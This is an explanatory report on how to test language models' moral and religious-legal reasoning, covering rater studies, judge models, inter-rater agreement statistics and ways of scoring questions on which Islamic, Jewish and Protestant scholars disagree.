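Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source of answers a strength, *β*, and assumes that raters prefer source *i*'s answer to source *j*'s with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*βᵢ* − *βⱼ*)). They set the strength of laypeople's answers to 0. GPT-4o's strength of 0.33 on identifying relevant features means that raters would prefer its answer to a layperson's 58 per cent of the time. The table converts the other strengths on this ability in the same way.

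| Model | Beats the layperson's answer, published cases | Beats the layperson's answer, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The change is real for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the differences are small. On the new cases, no model differed significantly from the laypeople in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

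The second experiment also changed several things at once. The cases were new to the models, the wording gave fewer moral hints, and the relevant facts were harder to find, so it's unclear which change mattered. The human answers came from a different group of people, who may have written better answers than the first group. The researchers chose the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer, which favours the humans. GPT-4o had helped to rewrite the new cases, which might have made them easier for it to read. A better design would give each model the same unpublished case in two versions, one tidy and one cluttered with irrelevant detail, and compare its answers.

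The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, and the raters found them no better than the laypeople's. The philosophers may have been no better at everyday dilemmas, or the raters may have failed to recognise what the philosophers did well. In the same way, laypeople judging fatwas could easily prefer a clear, friendly answer to one that distinguishes correctly between two Hanafi authorities.

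For a religious test, the fifth ability, identifying missing information, deserves more attention than it usually gets. A mufti who receives a vague question about a divorce will often ask what words the husband used and what he meant by them, because the ruling may depend on that. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than the laypeople at identifying missing information but worse at finding the relevant facts in the story. A tester could leave a decisive fact out of some cases and give the model credit for asking about it.

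### Scoring more than the verdict

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested models on their verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning, and three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. None checked whether a model's justification actually led to its verdict. Nearly all the papers presented cases with the relevant facts already picked out, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model.

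They argue that most complicated moral questions have no single right answer to test against, because reasonable people disagree about them. They would judge a model by whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it justifies them adequately, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. To evaluate a justification, they suggest breaking the reasoning into steps and comparing the model with human experts at each step. The four scores in the protocol above follow the same idea.

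These criteria fit a religious tradition fairly well. Islamic law also allows for reasonable mistakes. In a well-known saying of the Prophet, a judge who does his best earns two rewards if his ruling is right and one if it is wrong. The main difference is that a tradition accepts a narrower range of answers than ordinary moral debate does. Many thoughtful people see nothing wrong with a glass of wine at dinner, but a model that gave this as an Islamic ruling would be mistaken. So experts still need to mark the ruling itself, and to decide beforehand which rulings are acceptable.

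### Good prose and bad citations

Judges can mistake good writing for good reasoning. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its style. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced their raters too, and suggest having a model rephrase the human answers or having humans rephrase the model's.

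Experts probably notice more than the public does, but fluent prose may still sway them because they are busy and it is easier to read. The tester can measure this effect by planting pairs of answers among the real ones. In each pair, one scholar writes a sound argument in clumsy prose, and another writes a polished argument with a deliberate mistake, such as treating an act that is only disliked as forbidden. If the judges prefer the polished answer in 12 of 20 pairs, their marks are weak evidence of how well the other answers are reasoned.

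Citations cause a different problem, because a judge has to look them up. Legal research software can get them wrong even when it has real documents to search. Elmahjub and colleagues cite a study in which Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, answered 65 per cent of legal questions accurately and gave invented or unfounded information in 17 per cent. The rate of invented or unfounded information was 33 per cent for a competitor from Westlaw and 43 per cent for GPT-4 without access to a legal database. A rabbi who reads that the *Shulḥan Arukh*, Joseph Karo's law code, permits something "in a case of great loss" may accept it because it sounds right. A research assistant should therefore check each citation before the judges see the answers, and record whether the passage exists and says what the answer claims.

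This check doesn't work on answers that don't name their sources. A judge can't look up "most scholars agree", and one who agrees with the claim will probably let it pass. Short fatwas often omit their sources too, so it would be unfair to expect a model to supply them unprompted. The tester should ask everyone for exact references and give no marks for sources to an answer without any. The studies based on The Ethicist don't help with this, since an advice column seldom needs to cite anything.

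### Can another model do the judging?

Expert judging is slow. If a test has 40 cases with six answers each, and two judges read every answer, that makes 480 readings. At 20 minutes each, they take 160 hours. A judge model could do the same work in minutes for very little money, so testers will want to use one.

A judge model can replace experts better on some tasks than on others. In a 2023 study, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had models compare pairs of chatbot answers to general questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other (81 per cent). But when the researchers padded answers by repeating points in different words, two weaker judge models preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9 per cent of the time.

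Agreement seems to be lower when the subject needs a specialist. Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues (2025) compared judge models with dietitians and mental-health professionals, who chose between pairs of answers in their own fields. The models agreed with the dietitians on 68 per cent of choices and with the mental-health professionals on 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

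The two Islamic law experts who checked o3's marking of IslamicLegalBench mostly agreed with it, but o3 had a reference answer to compare each response with. A new case usually has none, so the judge model itself needs the standards being tested. If it lacks them, it may reward faults it would have made itself. Using several judge models gives limited protection, because models trained on similar text can share a bias. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* checked its scoring with three judge models, but their agreement doesn't show that a philosopher would agree with them.

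It makes sense to split the grading between experts and a judge model. The model can search the text of a book for a quoted passage and check whether an answer mentions each objection on a list that scholars wrote. Experts should grade the inference, at least until the tester has compared their grades with the model's on a sample of perhaps 60 answers. The sample should include the planted answers, because a judge model that agrees with experts on ordinary answers may still miss a well-written mistake.

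### Who may issue a ruling?

Many religious scholars would object that a machine can't issue a ruling, however good its argument is. The traditions have long restricted who may do so. Al-Nawawī, a thirteenth-century Shāfiʿī jurist, required a mufti to be a learned, trustworthy and upright Muslim adult of sound mind. A mufti could be a slave, a woman, blind, or mute, provided that a mute mufti could write or communicate by signs. So a written answer is acceptable if its writer meets conditions of faith, character and accountability as well as knowledge.

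Rabbinic ordination traditionally certifies that a person may decide questions of Jewish law, and the Talmud condemns students who give rulings before they are qualified. The Vatican's 2025 document on artificial intelligence, *Antiqua et nova*, says that only humans are truly moral agents, who make free decisions and accept their consequences. Egypt's Dār al-Iftāʾ, the state body that issues fatwas, holds that AI can help muftis but can't replace them.

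These positions concern standing, meaning who has the authority to rule. A model could have no standing and still reason well, just as a law student may write a better analysis than the judge even though only the judge's decision binds the parties. An ordained rabbi can argue badly and still have the authority to answer his congregation. The same separation appears in a report in al-Tirmidhī's hadith collection, which says that anyone who interprets the Qur'an merely by his own opinion has erred even if he is right. Many scholars consider the report weak.

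Standing and reasoning are partly linked, though. If piety or pastoral experience improves a mufti's judgment, people who have them should give better answers, and blind judges may notice the difference. If they don't, a believer may still prefer the mufti, because he answers to God and to his colleagues for his advice, and the questioner can go back to him if it turns out badly. A blind comparison is poorly suited to measuring this preference because it hides who wrote each answer.

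The tester can word the judges' task so that the scores don't depend on whether a machine has the standing to issue a fatwa. "Would you accept this fatwa?" could lead a judge to say no because a machine may have written it, so a better question is "If a student of yours had submitted this, how well does it argue from its sources?", which is only about the reasoning. Calling the texts "answers" or "drafts" instead of fatwas may also persuade more scholars to take part. Some will still refuse because they think that marking a machine's work makes it look legitimate. The panel will then lean towards scholars who are comfortable with AI, so the tester should report how many people declined and any reasons they gave.

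## How can a test be scored when experts disagree or the question is still open?

Two scholars marking the same answers to new cases will sometimes give different marks. Before deciding what the marks show about a model, the tester needs to know how often the scholars disagreed and why.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two experts each read 100 answers and mark every ruling valid or invalid.

| | Expert 2: valid | Expert 2: invalid |
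|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: valid | 60 | 10 |
| Expert 1: invalid | 10 | 20 |

The two experts agree on 80 answers, but they would agree on some even without reading them. Each expert calls 70 per cent of the answers valid. If both marked at random at that rate, they would both say "valid" 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "invalid" 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree 58 per cent of the time by chance.

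In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa (κ), that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The experts could have beaten chance by 42 points and actually beat it by 22, a little over half.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the marks are the same. If two experts each call 95 of 100 answers valid and give the same mark to 92, chance agreement is 90.5 per cent and kappa is only 0.16. A panel that marks mostly good answers may well get a similar result, so the tester should publish the full table of marks along with kappa.

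### What the experts on IslamicLegalBench agreed about

To check o3's marking of their benchmark, Elmahjub and colleagues had two experts in Islamic law grade 140 answers from its moderate and high tiers. The experts worked separately and did not see o3's marks. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.73 on the marks and 0.72 on whether an answer contained invented material. o3's agreement with each expert on the marks was higher, at 0.78 and 0.84.

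This does not mean that o3 knew more Islamic law than the experts. All three had the same reference answers and written manual. Suppose o3 always gives the mark the manual requires, and each expert does so 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If there are only two possible marks, each expert agrees with o3 on 90 per cent of the answers, but the experts agree with each other on only 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). So whichever marker applies the manual most literally will appear to agree best with the others.

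The kappa of 0.73 shows that trained people can apply a reference answer consistently. Careful graders would agree just as well when applying an incomplete one, such as the benchmark's list of conditions for an advance sale. The kappa is also of little use for open questions, which have no reference answer.

Elmahjub and colleagues write that the schools reach different but valid rulings from the same texts, and that a test should therefore assess whether reasoning is coherent within a school's method. But they mark each response against a single reference answer, even though they acknowledge that some questions have several valid answers. A single reference is adequate for most of their items, which are about what a particular book contains.

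### Why experts disagree

Sometimes one expert has made a mistake. She may not have noticed that the model's answer relies on a report scholars consider forged, and she would change her mark if a colleague pointed it out.

At other times the experts disagree because each has marked correctly by the rules of their own school. Hanbalis hold that a man must pray the five daily prayers in congregation if he can. According to a question in the test by Abdelaal and colleagues, Shafi'is treat this as a communal duty, and Malikis only recommend it. If a model tells a healthy man who lives next to a mosque that he may pray at home, a Hanbali will mark the answer wrong and a Maliki will mark it right. Each could also mark it by the other's rules if the tester asked.

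Some experts would refuse to do that because they reject the other side's standards. The eleventh-century jurist Ibn Ḥazm, two of whose books are among IslamicLegalBench's sources, denied that analogy could establish law. A judge who agreed with him would give no credit for even a careful analogy on the benchmark's twelve analogy questions.

The tester can partly separate the causes of disagreement by having the experts mark the disputed answers again. Suppose two experts disagree on 20 of 100 answers. They read each other's reasons, with names removed so that neither defers to a senior colleague, and agree that 8 of the disagreements were slips. The tester then asks them to mark the other 12 by the rules of one named school, and they agree on 7 more. The last 5 probably reflect a dispute over standards or a point on which that school is divided.

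Testers often settle disagreements by taking the majority's mark. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as part of what researchers should study, and cites Davani and colleagues, who found that majority voting can erase important differences between markers. On a panel of three Hanafis and two Shāfiʿīs, the majority could fail every well-argued answer based on Shāfiʿī premises.

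Averaging the marks loses information too. Suppose two experts each give a ruling a 50 per cent chance of being valid, while two others disagree, one certain that it is valid and the other certain that it isn't. Both pairs average 50 per cent, but the first pair thinks the question is open and each expert in the second thinks it is settled. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate models' readings of literature, recommends keeping each expert's probabilities and explanations so that one expert's uncertainty isn't mistaken for disagreement between experts.

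### How traditions record disagreement

Religious traditions faced this problem long before testers did, and their records often show whether a question is settled, disputed or unanswered.

Muslim jurists call disagreement among qualified scholars *ikhtilāf*, and the four main Sunni schools generally accept one another's rulings as legitimate. Ibn Rushd, who recorded the dispute over wine, wrote a book on such disagreements. He usually gives the cause of each one, such as an ambiguous word in the Qur'an or two conflicting reports about the Prophet. The book is probably in models' training data, so a tester could ask a model to identify the cause of a newer dispute.

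Jurists also disagreed about whether such questions have a right answer. Al-Ghazālī (d. 1111) held that where no decisive text exists, every qualified jurist who does his best is correct. Others held that only one answer is correct and that God excuses those who miss it. This second view fits better with the Prophet's saying about a judge's two rewards. Either way, a tester who doesn't know which answer is right can only score how well the model argues for the one it gives.

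In the Talmud, a question that the rabbis could not resolve often ends with the word *teiku*, "let it stand". Before Passover, Jews search their houses for leavened food. In the tractate Pesachim (10b), Rava asks what happens if a mouse runs into a searched house with a loaf in its mouth and a mouse runs out with a loaf. It might be a different mouse, so the first loaf may still be in the house. He then asks harder versions, including one where a weasel comes out carrying both the mouse and the loaf, and the discussion ends in *teiku*.

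When the Talmud leaves a question unresolved, a person still has to decide what to do about the loaf, so later authorities developed default rules. In general, they rule strictly if the possible prohibition comes from the Torah and leniently if it comes only from the rabbis, and in disputes over money they leave the money with the person who already has it. A model should therefore know which default applies, as well as that the question is unresolved.

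In the tractate Eduyot (1:5), the rabbis ask why the Mishnah records an individual's view against the majority when the law follows the majority. They answer that a later court may prefer the individual's view and rely on it. In the next paragraph, Rabbi Judah gives nearly the opposite reason. If someone later claims to have received the minority view as a tradition, others can tell him that the majority rejected it.

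A tester who asks a model to rely on a minority opinion has to know why the tradition preserved it. People may still rely on some minority opinions, for example in an emergency, while others survive only as a record of what the majority rejected. A model that uses an opinion of the second kind as support has made a mistake, even if it cites the opinion accurately.

In December 2006, the law committee of the American Conservative movement approved contradictory legal opinions (responsa) on homosexuality. A responsum needs only six votes from the committee's 25 voting members to become an approved position. One responsum, by Rabbis Elliot Dorff, Daniel Nevins and Avram Reisner, kept the biblical ban on anal sex between men but lifted the rabbinic prohibitions on other same-sex intimacy and allowed gay men and lesbians to become rabbis. It relied on a Talmudic principle that human dignity can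 override rabbinic prohibitions. Another, by Rabbi Joel Roth, rejected this use of the principle and upheld the traditional prohibition. Individual Conservative rabbis could follow either.

A test with a single reference answer to whether Conservative law permits the ordination of gay men would mark one of two approved positions wrong. The correct answer is that the committee approved both, and a good answer would add that the rabbis disagreed about how far the dignity principle extends.

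### What happens when a test leaves out disputed questions

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' advice upholds the user's professed faith. It contains 555 dilemmas across seven religious traditions and a secular one. For each dilemma, two judge models received the relevant passages and the direction that faithful advice should take. The judges scored every conversation from −1, for advice that runs against the user's tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise companion from that tradition would endorse.

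The first version of the Protestant part had 100 dilemmas from six groups of denominations and a single guide for all of them. With the guide, the tested models averaged +0.79 on the Lutheran dilemmas and only +0.32 on the Methodist ones. Kadous and colleagues concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and dropped this version.

The researchers had a language model answer 50 ordinary pastoral questions seven times, each time from the authoritative texts of a different Protestant tradition. Other models compared the answers. The seven answers gave the same practical advice on 39 questions, differed only in emphasis on 3, and disagreed in substance on 8, mainly about the use of force, oaths, bodily and calendar rules, and money and household rules. From the 39, the researchers removed one question on which every tradition's texts were silent and two on which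 mainline and evangelical churches disagree. The final version has the other 36.

The other parts avoid disputes in similar ways. The Jewish part refers people to their own rabbi wherever there is a genuine dispute. The Sunni part relies on a hadith collection that scholars teach across the schools, which keeps it out of current controversies.

Leaving out the eight questions on which the traditions disagree in substance, about one in six, is sensible if the purpose is to find out whether models give believers advice that conflicts with their faith. A wrong reference answer on a disputed question would penalise good advice. But these questions best test argument, because to answer them a model would have to know how a particular tradition reasons. A Lutheran and a Mennonite would give the same advice on the 36 remaining questions, so a model could do well by offering advice that nearly any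 Protestant would accept. Kadous and colleagues say that they have "no method yet" for scoring the disputed questions, and that their Protestant score is therefore an upper bound on how well a model serves any particular Protestant.

The two judge models gave identical scores to about 75 per cent of the responses, and their scores correlated at 0.83. No human scored the conversations. As on IslamicLegalBench, the judges' agreement is mostly evidence that they applied the same guidance in the same way.

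### Scoring within a named school

The simplest way to keep a disputed question in a test is to say whose rules apply. Anabaptists, including Mennonites, have traditionally refused to swear oaths, because Jesus told his followers not to swear at all. The Reformed churches' Westminster Confession allows an oath that a lawful authority requires. Suppose a court's new software records every witness as "sworn", including those who chose to affirm instead. The tester can ask whether an Anabaptist may testify there, and then whether a Presbyterian may.

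The Presbyterian case is easy, but for the Anabaptist, the model has to work out whether the wrong is in the words the witness speaks or in what the court records. A model that gives both witnesses the same reasons is probably not using either tradition's standards.

Naming the tradition matters because models don't reliably infer it. In FaithfulBench, one line saying that the user was a practising Muslim raised the average score on the Sunni dilemmas, measured after the user pushed back against the model's first answer, from −0.05 to +0.45.

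Jurists within a school also disagree. One question in IslamicLegalBench describes a man who guarantees that a debtor will appear in court the next day, and promises to pay the debt of 100 dinars if the debtor doesn't. The debtor fails to appear. Abū Ḥanīfa and Abū Yūsuf hold the guarantor liable. Muḥammad al-Shaybānī agrees only if the creditor had proved the debt before the guarantee. All three were Hanafis, so asking for "the Hanafi ruling" would not be enough. The tester could name the jurist, or ask for the ruling that Hanafi muftis now follow.

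### Accepting any competent answer

A tester can instead give credit for any ruling that a competent scholar could defend, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose for moral questions. *GrowLoop* (2026) uses a similar rule to evaluate conversation quality. Its expert raters agreed unanimously on only about half of the responses. The paper divides its cases into a consensus zone and a divergence zone, and in the divergence zone a system only has to stay within the range of reasonable human opinion.

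On a yes-or-no question, the range of accepted answers may include both yes and no. Random guessing would then always pass, so the ruling itself should earn no marks. The range is more useful when it excludes some answers. For example, the schools' positions on congregational prayer range from recommended to obligatory, so an answer that called it forbidden would fail.

A test that accepts any competent answer to each question can also miss contradictions between answers. Hanafis hold that bleeding breaks a person's ritual purity but that touching someone of the opposite sex does not. Shāfiʿīs hold the reverse. Suppose a model tells a man with a bleeding cut that he may still pray, and later tells him that touching his wife doesn't break his purity either. Each answer is correct in one of the schools, but if he has both bled and touched her, neither school would accept his prayer. Jurists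 call this kind of combination *talfīq*, and many of them forbid it. Testers can catch it by including linked questions and scoring each set together.

### Scoring steps and reports

Experts who disagree about a ruling may still agree about most of the argument. Dorff and Roth could both accept that the Talmud has a principle of human dignity that can override some rabbinic prohibitions, but they disagreed about whether it covers this case. The tester can score the shared steps as usual and record the experts' reasons wherever they disagree. *From annotation to reasoning* proposes a similar record for literary readings, listing the passages cited, the assumptions made, how they support the reading, and what might change it.

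If the tester scores only the steps on which everyone agrees, though, the hardest part of the argument goes untested, as it did with the Protestant questions. One remedy is to have the model state both sides' arguments on the disputed step and let each side grade the model's account of its own argument. Dorff's supporters would check whether the model had described their use of the dignity principle fairly, and Roth's supporters would do the same for his objection. Neither side has to accept the other's conclusion, and a model that could argue only for its preferred answer would do badly.

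The tester can also give a model credit for correctly reporting that a question is open. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) examined how AI tools deal with disputes among Muslim jurists, such as whether music is permissible. ChatGPT and Gemini were more likely than other tools to permit it conditionally, and the tools differed in how certain they sounded. Many answers also advised people to follow qualified scholars and avoid extremes. This advice is good but would fit almost any question, so it isn't evidence that a model understands the dispute over music.

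A model that always answers "scholars differ" would be right about every disputed question, so the test needs settled questions too. Suppose there are 50 of each. Model E gives that answer to 45 of the disputed questions and 30 of the settled ones, while model F gives it to 40 and 5. Model E identifies more disputes, but model F is much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. To earn full marks, an answer should also name the main positions and the point that divides them. A question that no scholar has yet addressed needs its own category, because "scholars differ" would be false. Recognising such a question is a different skill from declining to answer, which Atif and colleagues measured on questions that all had recorded rulings.

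### Comparing a model with the experts' own disagreements

A tester can also check whether a model differs from the experts more than they differ from one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical procedure for deciding when a model can replace a human marker. The procedure leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the rest. In tests of six models on ten datasets, models could sometimes replace people.

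The same comparison works for rulings. Suppose three scholars and a model each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Scholars A and B agree on 80 of them, A and C on 76, and B and C on 78. The model agrees with A on 79, with B on 75 and with C on 77.

| Scholar left out | That scholar's average agreement with the other two | The model's average agreement with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 76 |
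| B | 79 | 78 |
| C | 77 | 77 |

The model fits in almost as well as any of the scholars, but these averages can hide serious mistakes. The figures imply that all three scholars agreed on 67 questions. The model could have contradicted them on between two and ten of these without changing the table. A model that contradicts a unanimous panel ten times is much more worrying than one that usually sides with the lone dissenter when the panel splits, so the tester should report the unanimous questions separately.

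The comparison also becomes easier to pass as the experts disagree more. If the scholars agree on only half of a set of yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would match them about as well as they match each other. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a later version, replaces one human's marks with the model's and checks that the panel's agreement does not fall by more than a small margin. It does not need the same people to mark every item, and about 100 items are often enough. In its experiments with real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups. If the experts' kappa is close to 0, however, there is hardly any agreement to preserve, so a pass gives the tester almost no information.

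Using a judge model is riskiest on questions where experts disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter. With yes-or-no labels, the judge model scored 0.93 where the five were unanimous, 0.80 where a majority agreed, and about 0.76 where the most common label had less than a majority. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the label is less certain when people are divided. The labellers were not religious experts, but there is no obvious reason a judge model would do better on disputes among rabbis.

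### Does choosing the judges take a side?

A critic could object that whoever picks the judges has already taken a side. If a tradition is an argument partly about its own goods, as MacIntyre says, its members will also argue about who is competent to take part. Many Orthodox rabbis don't accept the Conservative law committee's rulings as Jewish law. An Orthodox panel would probably reject the Dorff responsum's argument, however well a model presented it, while a panel of Conservative rabbis might give it high marks. The result can also depend on when the panel is chosen. Roth and several other members resigned from the committee after the 2006 decision, so a panel drawn from it a year later would have leaned further towards Dorff's side.

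FaithfulBench shows how easily such choices enter a test. To check that the 36 Protestant questions represented Protestants generally, Kadous and colleagues compared them with two evangelical statements of belief. Their expert reviewer pointed out that mainline Protestants would not accept those statements as representative. For the Jewish part, they chose an eighteenth-century work on ethics, Moshe Chaim Luzzatto's *Mesillat Yesharim*, because they thought that no legal text could give accurate verdicts without its commentaries and responsa. That reason is fair, but the choice makes the Jewish part mainly a test of ethical guidance, not legal argument. For the three parts with complete reviews, the reviewers were among the paper's own authors, and each examined a sample of ten dilemmas.

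No panel of judges is neutral. A seminary's examiners are not neutral either, but their marks are still informative to people who know which seminary gave them. A tester can likewise state how the judges qualified and whose standards they applied. Calling the result a score for "Jewish law" would be misleading if all the judges came from one movement.

If a tradition is seriously divided, the tester can recruit a panel from each side and report their marks separately. If an Orthodox panel gives a model 3.2 out of 4 and a Conservative panel gives it 2.2, the average of 2.7 describes neither panel's opinion. Each panel should also mark a few arguments that its own scholars wrote, because one panel may be stricter than the other.

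The tester can also check the judges by giving them sound and unsound arguments for positions they reject. A judge who gives all of them failing marks is probably grading the conclusions rather than the reasoning. But excluding such judges takes a side, since some scholars believe that any argument against a settled ruling must contain a mistake, even if they can't find it. The tester could publish the scores both with and without these judges.

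Some findings don't depend on who the judges are. Orthodox and Conservative rabbis should agree that a quotation is invented, or that an answer misreports Roth's position. If the two panels also rank the models in the same order, the choice of judges probably mattered little. If they put different models first, the winner depends on the choice of judges, and the tester should report both rankings.
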